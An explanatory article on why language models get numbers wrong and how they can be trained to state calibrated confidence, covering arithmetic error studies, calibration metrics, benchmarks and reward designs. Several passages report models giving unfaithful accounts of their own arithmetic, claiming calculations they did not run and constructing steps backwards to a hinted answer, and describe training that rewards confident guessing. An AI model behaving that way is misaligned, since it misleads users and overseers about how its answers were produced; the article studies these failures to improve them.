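# Training AI models to warn users when their numbers are unreliable

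## What would it mean for a model to warn that a number is unreliable?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learned from text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask them for sums, tax figures, forecasts and engineering estimates. Some of the numbers they give are wrong, and most of the wrong ones are stated as fluently as the right ones. A warning is any statement by the model that a particular number may be wrong. It can be words, a percentage, a range, or a refusal to give the number.

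Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a 300,000 dollar loan at 6% over 30 years. For a loan P, a monthly rate r and n payments, the payment is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Here r is 0.06 / 12 = 0.005 and n is 360, which gives about 1,798.65 dollars. An assistant usually adds other numbers, such as today's average mortgage rate, the tax threshold that determines whether the interest is worth deducting, and a guess at the house's price in ten years. The right warning for each number depends on whether the model worked it out as text, received it from a tool, recalled it from training or estimated it.

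### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. It writes numbers the same way. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's software splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, so that 1798 becomes "179" and "8", while Google's Gemma 3 reads one digit at a time. Both models write the answer from left to right, but carrying runs from right to left. In 2,745 + 3,255 = 6,000, the leading 6 depends on a carry that starts in the units column, which the model has not yet written.

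In most of the addition errors that Bie and colleagues examined, the model had either shifted one of the two numbers sideways by a few places or made a carrying mistake, by carrying a one when a column summed to 9 or failing to when it summed to 10. Carrying mistakes are worse for a user because they tend to leave the rest of the answer intact. A payment of 1,788.65 dollars looks as plausible as one of 1,798.65. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a mechanism that would allow such isolated errors. In several small open models, largely separate groups of artificial neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. When they transplanted the units activity from another sum into 347 + 231, the answer changed from 578 to 573.

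Asking a model how it got a number is a weak check, because its account may not match what it did. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum while another determined its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of it. An appropriate warning for a number worked out as text is that the model did the arithmetic without a calculator and the user should redo it.

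A tool call, in which the model sends a request to an outside program such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine, avoids most of this. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, sets out the steps: the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The arithmetic is then as good as the calculator's, but the request can still be wrong. If the model asks for the loan's yearly payment and divides by twelve, a flawless calculator returns 1,816.22 dollars, which is plausible but about 18 dollars a month too much. Bie and colleagues also saw a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code make errors when it did not use the tool, or used it and copied the result wrongly. The user therefore needs a statement of what went into the calculation and whether it ran.

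Numbers that a model recalls can become outdated. The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026) puts the average US 30-year rate in early December 2026 at 7.21%, against 6.19% a year earlier. A model that recalls the older rate and calculates correctly will quote about 1,835 dollars a month on the 300,000 dollar loan, when a borrower at the current average would pay about 2,038. More reasoning does not help, and can make matters worse. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a legal question-answering system, reports that a model gave the 2025 US standard deduction for a single filer as 15,350 dollars, although Congress had raised it to 15,750. When told to reason step by step, the model started from the 2024 figure, added a plausible adjustment for inflation and arrived at 15,350 again. Looking up the tax authority's current figure fixed the error. A suitable warning for a recalled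 number gives its date and advises the user to look up the current figure.

Nobody can look up what the house will be worth in ten years. A 375,000 dollar house would be worth about 457,000 dollars by then if it grew in value by 2% a year, and about 611,000 if it grew by 5%. A single figure between those two is misleading even if the model has computed it correctly from its assumptions. To answer honestly, the model should give a range and state the assumptions behind it.

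None of these differences has to show in the text, and training has tended to hide them. After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the developers' software adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers more often. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Then "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) takes this point from Kalai and colleagues, who noticed that most benchmarks score answers the same way. The paper adds that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the initial learning from text, and that later training to follow instructions and please human raters makes their calibration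 worse even as their accuracy improves. Developers can instead make the score depend on the model's stated confidence, and much of the training work is based on this idea.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A model can easily have one without the other. In an invented example, a home buyer asks two models the same ten questions, and both give the same answers, seven right and three wrong. Model A states a confidence of either 90% or 50% for each answer, while Model B states 70% every time.

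| Number requested | Origin | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in 30 years | text | right | 90% | 70% |
| 20% deposit on the house | text | right | 90% | 70% |
| First month's interest | text | right | 90% | 70% |
| Monthly payment | tool | right | 90% | 70% |
| Total interest | tool | right | 90% | 70% |
| Payment over 15 years | text | right | 50% | 70% |
| Interest share of first payment | text | right | 50% | 70% |
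| Balance after ten years | text | wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Today's average rate | recalled | wrong | 50% | 70% |
| This year's standard deduction | recalled | wrong | 50% | 70% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. All five of Model A's answers at 90% confidence were right, a gap of 0.1. Two of its five answers at 50% were right, an accuracy of 40% and also a gap of 0.1. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. Model B gave all its answers at 70% confidence and 70% of them were right, so its ECE is zero, the best possible score.

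The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Model A gets (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.13, and Model B gets (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. The Murphy decomposition splits this score into the squared calibration gap, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus "resolution", which measures how far accuracy within each confidence group departs from overall accuracy. This gives 0.01 + 0.21 − 0.09 for Model A and 0 + 0.21 − 0 for Model B. The order has flipped because Model A's resolution more than offsets its calibration gap.

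AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Model A ranks 15 of them correctly and ties on 6, for 18 / 21, or about 0.86. Model B ties on all 21 and scores 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

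AUROC depends only on how a model ranks its numbers by confidence, so it can miss percentages that are too high. If Model A had stated 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.86, but a sensible buyer would not have checked anything. A usable percentage needs both calibration and discrimination. For someone deciding which number to check, though, a lack of discrimination is the more basic fault. A buyer who rechecks only Model A's five doubtful numbers catches all three errors, while Model B's buyer has to check every number or risk missing errors.

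Real systems show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence whose ECEs all lay between 0.035 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But agreement among a model's repeated answers had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. The pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each source, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), by Wang, Luo and colleagues, reports a reinforcement learning run that moved a model towards Model B by lowering ECE without raising AUROC.

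Some models do not even reach Model B's standard. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and computed Brier scores. Despite reasonable accuracy, several models scored worse than the baseline of 0.1875, which a guesser with a one-in-four chance of being right would get by stating 25% every time.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on discrimination in factual questions and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. These losses are a strong reason for a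 model to give a doubtful number with a warning when the only alternative is to withhold it.

Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, although calculating them requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer.

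The standard disclaimer has the same flaw as Model B. A line under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes is a constant confidence score in words. The line is true, and it tells a newcomer something about the assistant as a whole, but it carries no information about any particular answer. As Yona and colleagues put it, a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal". If three numbers in ten are wrong, the chance that any given number is wrong is 30% both before and after the user reads the disclaimer. With Model A, a stated confidence of 50% raises that chance to 60%, and a stated confidence of 90% lowers it to zero.

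### Having a signal, expressing it, acting on it

To do better than a disclaimer, a model must be able to detect when a number is likely to be wrong, tell the user, and act on that information. Psychologists make a related distinction between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) organises its review of language-model research around that distinction.

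A model can be trained to warn about an error only if something inside it distinguishes that error from a right answer. AUROCs well above 0.5 show that some such signal usually exists, but it is less clear what the signal tracks. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of the same model saved at different points in its training, focusing on questions that one copy got right and another got wrong. A score that reflects only how hard a question looks can't separate right answers from wrong ones on this subset, because both copies answered the same question. For one model on Jeopardy questions, a confidence score based on how much probability the model gave its own answer reached an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions but only 0.760 on this subset. So part of the score's apparent ability to detect the model's errors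 came from features of the questions, such as how hard they looked.

A model can also have internal information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity carries well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction, and that the confidence they state in words lies along another, almost at right angles to it. Reading the internal signal and steering the stated confidence to match improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains the mismatch by arguing that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right. That seems about right for "I'm 95% sure" from a model that hasn't been trained to state its confidence accurately, but the first paper's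 calibration gains suggest it goes too far as a claim about what models can learn.

Acting on the signal means declining to answer, looking up the mortgage rate or handing the loan formula to a calculator. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured several models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second. They also altered the internal confidence signal directly in one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they boosted the signal and more when they suppressed it. This is good evidence that confidence affects whether a model abstains, but it does not do so dependably. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to include in the analysis.

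Training can make a model's warnings catch more of its wrong answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) taught a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever that reasoning was doubtful, and used the marker, together with a reading of the model's internal state, to decide when to search for evidence. Training raised the share of wrong answers sent to the search step from 15.1% to 88.2%.

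## Which numbers do models get wrong, and how often?

Errors in addition are easy to collect because anyone can generate random sums and check the answers with a calculator. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a large collection. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 additions of two random numbers of that length, and they asked seven models to write just the answer. They marked leniently, counting a reply as right if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it, even beside a wrong one.

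Six of the seven models became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, did better because it usually ran a short script.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

The models made most of their errors by shifting a number or by making a mistake at a close carry, which is a column that sums to 9 or 10. Together, these two kinds of mistake explain 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Claude's errors were mostly at close carries, while the other two models mostly shifted a number.

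Misaligning a number in a sum tends to produce an answer of the wrong size. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Anyone with a rough idea of the total would catch that, but could easily miss a carry error that leaves the answer close to the correct one.

GPT-5's accuracy also rose and fell every three digits as numbers got longer. When digits are grouped in threes, a 12-digit number fills four groups, while a 13-digit number has one digit left over. GPT-5 did better when no digits were left over. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which seem to group digits the same way, tended to shift a number by exactly three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read single digits, tended to shift it by one. Grouping may still help on balance, since the single-digit models shifted numbers more often overall. But it can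 make adding longer numbers easier for a model than adding slightly shorter ones, which no user could guess from the question.

Close carries follow a simpler rule if a model gets every ordinary column right and fails at each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − p)^n. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten sum to 9 and nine sum to 10, so about 19% of columns are close carries. (The share is the same when the column to the right carries a one.) Adding two 40-digit numbers involves about 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 close carries. If p is 0.02, the chance of a correct sum is 0.98^7.6, or about 86%.

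At the same p, a model gets almost 98% of six-digit additions right, and these are typical of the sums people usually need. Each has 1.14 close carries on average. Thirty of them have about 34 close carries in total, so the chance that all thirty are right is only about 50%.

To test the rule, Bie and colleagues picked additions with exactly 15 close carries, set p to match each model's overall error rate, and looked at where the first carrying error occurred. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first failure is p(1 − p)^i. The results often matched this prediction closely, with the best match for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry, so the rule is only approximate. It is still useful for warnings because much of the risk depends on the number of close carries, which software can count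 from the question itself.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of why close carries cause so much trouble. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and examined its internal activity at each digit of the answer. On their account, the model forms a continuous estimate of what the columns to the right add up to, and then rounds it down to get the carry. The quantity it estimates is

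Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

A small error in the estimate does no harm when Φ is 1.51. But in 2,745 + 3,255, Φ for the thousands column is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01, or exactly 1. The slightest underestimate turns the carry into 0, and the answer begins with 5 instead of 6. Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered where Φ was near a whole number. When two numbers are added, a column sum of 9 puts Φ just below 1, and a column sum of 10 puts it at 1 or just above. Their account therefore also predicts the errors that Bie and colleagues saw in much larger models, although Wen and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism only in the small model.

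A model that adds well in one format can also fail when the format changes. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and it got 92% of them right. When Shintani padded each number with an extra zero, writing 049+007 for 49+07, the model got 0.08% right. A model this small is poor evidence about commercial models, but the result is a reason not to assume that accuracy in one format carries over to another.

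### Multiplication

Multiplication is harder than addition because a digit of the answer can depend on several partial products and the carries between them. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that, after standard training, models with two to twelve layers got fewer than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) reports results for five small open models on 16,991 multiplications. The models had to answer directly, with no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and fell steeply as the numbers grew. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right but 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit ones.

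Bolton and colleagues fitted Wen and colleagues' account of addition to the two-digit products of Qwen3.5-2B, but it predicted the errors worse than a flat average did. In the tens column, 92.7% of the model's wrong digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even, against about 44% expected by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma, so it probably reflects something about the Qwen family rather than multiplication in general.

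The size of the errors matters more to users. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Checking that the product is about the right size would miss most of these errors.

### Late-2026 models

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested some successors to the leading models that Bie and colleagues studied. The 220 problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with twenty problems at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and erred only on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, where their error rates were 7.5%, 10% and 32.5% respectively.

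None of the three made a mistake on the other 180 problems. That is a large improvement, though a model that failed on 1.7% of such problems would still get all 180 right about one time in twenty. If GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were all close carries, then by the independent-error rule its p would be roughly 0.0006, and it would get 30 six-digit additions all right about 98% of the time. Three errors are enough to estimate only the order of magnitude of p.

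The remaining errors are hard to notice. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong sums were complete answers, well within the length limit and in the same form as its correct ones. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, got between 149 and 199 problems right. They mostly failed because they reached the length limit before finishing, and a user can notice that the answer is missing.

Accuracy varies widely between models. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test last updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplication problems, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. The page reports that in May 2025 no model solved the hardest problem, multiplying two nine-digit numbers. However, the answer key for that problem was wrong at the time because JavaScript had rounded it, and sanand0 did not rerun the older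 models, so some of the apparent progress may be due to that error.

High scores on samples like these don't guarantee that the next answer will be correct. Mohsenvand proves that for any finite set of tests, some possible model passes them all but fails on a longer problem, if each step of its calculation can draw on all the earlier ones, as in written reasoning. Mohsenvand's own system avoids this by showing a small model only three cells of a worksheet at a time. Only 2,446 such views can occur, so checking all of them guarantees correct arithmetic at any length, provided that the surrounding software is also correct. The system solved all 220 problems.

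*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes reading a numeral correctly from carrying out a procedure on it. A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9, or does not treat 0.5, ½ and 50% as the same quantity, has failed at reading the numerals. In this survey, from August 2026, Ni writes that frontier models "routinely" fail at simple comparisons, fractions and the addition of large integers. Mohsenvand's results show that "routinely" is too strong for addition by the best current models, but Mohsenvand did not test comparisons or fractions.

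Models made these errors in the same period that they produced some remarkable mathematics. Bolton and colleagues note that AI has resolved several of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and well above that for Claude Fable 5.

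A model can prove theorems and still get totals wrong. A system that searches for a proof can fail many times before it succeeds, because a proof checker can reject every attempt with a wrong step. A total in a chat reply is usually a single attempt that nothing has checked, so a model's success with theorems is weak evidence that the total is right.

### Everyday problems

The ORCA benchmark (Omni Research on Calculation in AI) uses questions closer to ordinary life than adding 40-digit numbers, on topics such as loans, body mass, recipes and circuits. In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five models on 500 of these questions for *The ORCA Benchmark*. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 63%, followed by Grok 4 with 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 with 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 with 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 45.2%.

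Omni Calculator, which published the ORCA benchmark, provides online calculators, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. Its own calculators also supplied the answer key. *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math* advises readers to double-check every number an AI gives them. This is safe advice, but like any standing disclaimer, it doesn't help readers decide which number to check first.

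Herambourg and colleagues' examples are more informative than the totals. The shares below are out of all wrong answers in the first round.

| Error | Share | Question | Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% | Body mass index at 180 lb and 5 ft 3 in | 31.9 | 31.8 (Gemini) |
| Calculation | 33.4% | $50,000 after 18 months at 5%, compounded weekly | $53,892.27 | $53,908.65 (ChatGPT) |
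| Wrong formula | 13.4% | Area of a six-pointed star with 5 cm sides | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² (DeepSeek) |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | Adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kg at six weeks | 57.32 lb | 26.32 lb (DeepSeek) |
| Misread input | 4.7% | Power lost in a resistor that feeds seven LEDs | 42 mW | 294 mW (Claude) |

An answer scored 1 if it matched the key to the last displayed digit and 0 otherwise. ChatGPT's error of about 16 dollars in 54,000 therefore scored 0, as did Claude's sevenfold error. Many users would forgive the rounding errors, which made up about 29% of Gemini's mistakes. Without them, its score would rise from 63% to about 74%. The errors at the bottom of the table are rarer but much larger. A calculator would not have prevented them, because multiplying the wrong current by the right voltage gives a wrong power even if the multiplication is exact.

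Some of the key's answers depend on assumptions that the questions don't state. One question concerns a 35-year-old who has $40,000, saves $500 a month until 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The key's answer is $1,009,919.76, which is the total if the saver deposits each year's $6,000 as a lump sum at the end of the year. If each monthly deposit starts earning immediately at the same annual return, the total is about $1,030,900. Grok's answer of $1,056,211.38 matches neither. But a model that gave the second figure and explained its assumption would also have scored zero, even though that answer would have served a saver well.

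ORCA tested the models through each company's public interface and does not report whether a calculator or code ran behind any given answer, so it is unclear how much of this arithmetic the models did as text. ORCA therefore measures how often the whole product was wrong. Its figures of 45% to 63% are not comparable with the scores for plain arithmetic, let alone with [tests of financial advice], where the user's circumstances also matter.

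A second round in early 2026 tested four newer free models. Omni Calculator's *Gemini Scores Ahead in New ORCA Benchmark, Outpacing ChatGPT Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Flash got nearly three-quarters of the questions right. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a few points, and Grok 4.1 dropped slightly. Newer models have since overtaken these too, so neither round is a good guide to error rates at the end of 2026.

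Between the rounds, calculation errors rose from 33% to 40% of all mistakes, while rounding errors fell from 35% to 26%. A fall in rounding errors raises the share of every other kind of error, so the shares alone aren't enough to support Omni Calculator's conclusion that models have become better at presenting numbers than at computing them. Gemini's calculation errors fell by 15%, while ChatGPT's rose by 12%.

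In the second round, models that were wrong twice on the same question often gave a different wrong answer the second time. This happened in 69% of cases for DeepSeek, 65% for ChatGPT, 55% for Grok and 46% for Gemini. Asking again is therefore a useful check, because if the answer changes, at least one of the two is wrong. But it would have missed more than half of the repeated errors by Gemini, the most accurate of the four. Asking a different model has a similar limit, because models tended to fail on the same questions in the first round, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65.

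Omni Calculator writes that chatbots almost never express uncertainty. The study did not count how often this happened, but refusals made up only 0.6% of the wrong answers.

### How a model describes its own arithmetic

When a user asks a model how it calculated a number, the answer is weak evidence of the method it used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 showed. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints. If so, a correct explanation of the method taught in school is not evidence that the model used it.

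Some of Claude's accounts of its calculations were accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and that step also appeared in its internal activity. On the harder cosine problem, when given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that led to the hinted value. The methods capture only part of a model's computation, and this model is now old. Still, a user who asks whether their mortgage payment shouldn't be nearer 1,900 dollars may get steps constructed to reach that figure.

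Written steps are still worth having, because a user can redo each one on a calculator whether or not the model followed them.

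## How can a model be trained to say how likely it is to be right?

Few users will redo every calculation. If a model gave an accurate percentage chance that each number was right, users could see which numbers to check first. Arithmetic is convenient for training a model to do this, because software can write the questions and mark the answers.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, to say how likely its answers were to be right. Their test, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of question, subdivided by number of digits and by format. GPT-3 did well on some and badly on others, but not the same ones as a person would, so it could not score well by imitating how people express doubt.

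To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type and used its accuracy on that type as the confidence label. If it got 19% of one type of rounding question right, every answer to that type was labeled 19%, including the correct ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 10,000 such examples of addition, subtraction and similar tasks. They kept GPT-3's original answers and trained it only to state its confidence.

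They tested the trained model on two new sets of questions. One set covered multiplication, division, remainders and percentages. The other had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions but 65% on the questions with many right answers, so a model that had only learned to sound doubtful would do badly on them. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

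| Source of confidence | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability GPT-3 gave the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of the word "True" after the answer, also fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One fixed percentage, chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentages were clearly the best on questions with many right answers, although they were still too low. On multiplication and division, they were no better than using the same percentage for every question, which did well because those questions were not much harder for GPT-3 than the training questions.

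Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned that long numbers are hard. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than the fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication and division, scoring 0.177 against 0.127 (lower is better). The paper also gives GPT-3's score on this set as 0.155, so small differences should not count for much. Showing GPT-3 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover very little of arithmetic, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some information about its own accuracy.

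The method's weakness is its labels. GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label even though the model always gets it right. A model can learn from such labels which types of question it tends to get wrong, but a user with thirty totals of the same type needs to know which total is wrong. Lin and colleagues thought it would be more principled to use reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating one's true probability. They chose labelled examples because OpenAI's interface made that easier.

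### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correct answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds no matter how little the model knows about the answer, and compare the model to a student who bluffs on an exam with no penalty for mistakes.

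OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how scoring by accuracy affects rankings, using results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

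Kalai and colleagues also prove that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, it will make some errors even if the text contained none. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof makes simplifying assumptions and covers only the first stage of training. But a little-known tax allowance or a bank's arrangement fee is much like a birthday, because the model can't work out the figure from anything else it has learned.

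Their remedy is to charge for errors. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from answering, while one with a 70% chance expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

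With that penalty, o4-mini would score −2.01 points per question on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −0.56. The newer model now ranks first, but it would have scored higher by declining every question. Neither model had been told about the penalty, however, so in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the scoring rule into each question. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the threshold rose. They were still too confident to decline often enough, and all four scored below zero when an error lost the equivalent of 3 or 9 points.

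A threshold also has to suit everyone who reads the answer. Someone comparing lenders might accept a payment figure that has a 70% chance of being right, while someone about to sign a contract would not. If the model states an accurate percentage, each user can apply their own threshold.

### A reward for accurate percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to produce an answer and a percentage together. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

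z − (c − z)²

The first term is the usual score for correctness, and the second subtracts the squared gap that the Brier score measures. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is p² − (c − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and c is the confidence the model states. For any answer, the model does best by stating c = p, because any other value lowers the expected reward by (c − p)². The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24.

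Damani and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One set of training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), and its ECE was 0.37. Training with RLCR gave almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, with an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03.

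The researchers then gave the same models six other tests, including trivia, science and school mathematics. Training on correctness alone had worsened calibration on these unfamiliar tasks, raising ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR lowered it to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68, without reducing accuracy. Even so, a model that stated 80% confidence in answers that were right 59% of the time would also have an ECE of 0.21. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

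RLCR changes the reward and has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a percentage. The reward matters much more than the analysis. On HotpotQA, a model trained only on correctness and then told to write the analysis still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. An RLCR model told to skip the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens as the full method.

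Guo and colleagues, who also trained a model to mark doubtful reasoning, used the same reward in a separate experiment on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that the model made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Examining the model's internal activity, they found that training had mostly sharpened an existing confidence signal, which is consistent with the 50-example result with GPT-3.

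The meaning of the percentage depends on how developers mark answers during training. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. If a developer marked loan payments as strictly as the ORCA benchmark marks its everyday problems, a model would learn to state low confidence both in a payment that might be a cent out and in one that might be out by a factor of seven, and a borrower needs to be able to tell the two apart. One way to avoid this is to train the model to give a range instead.

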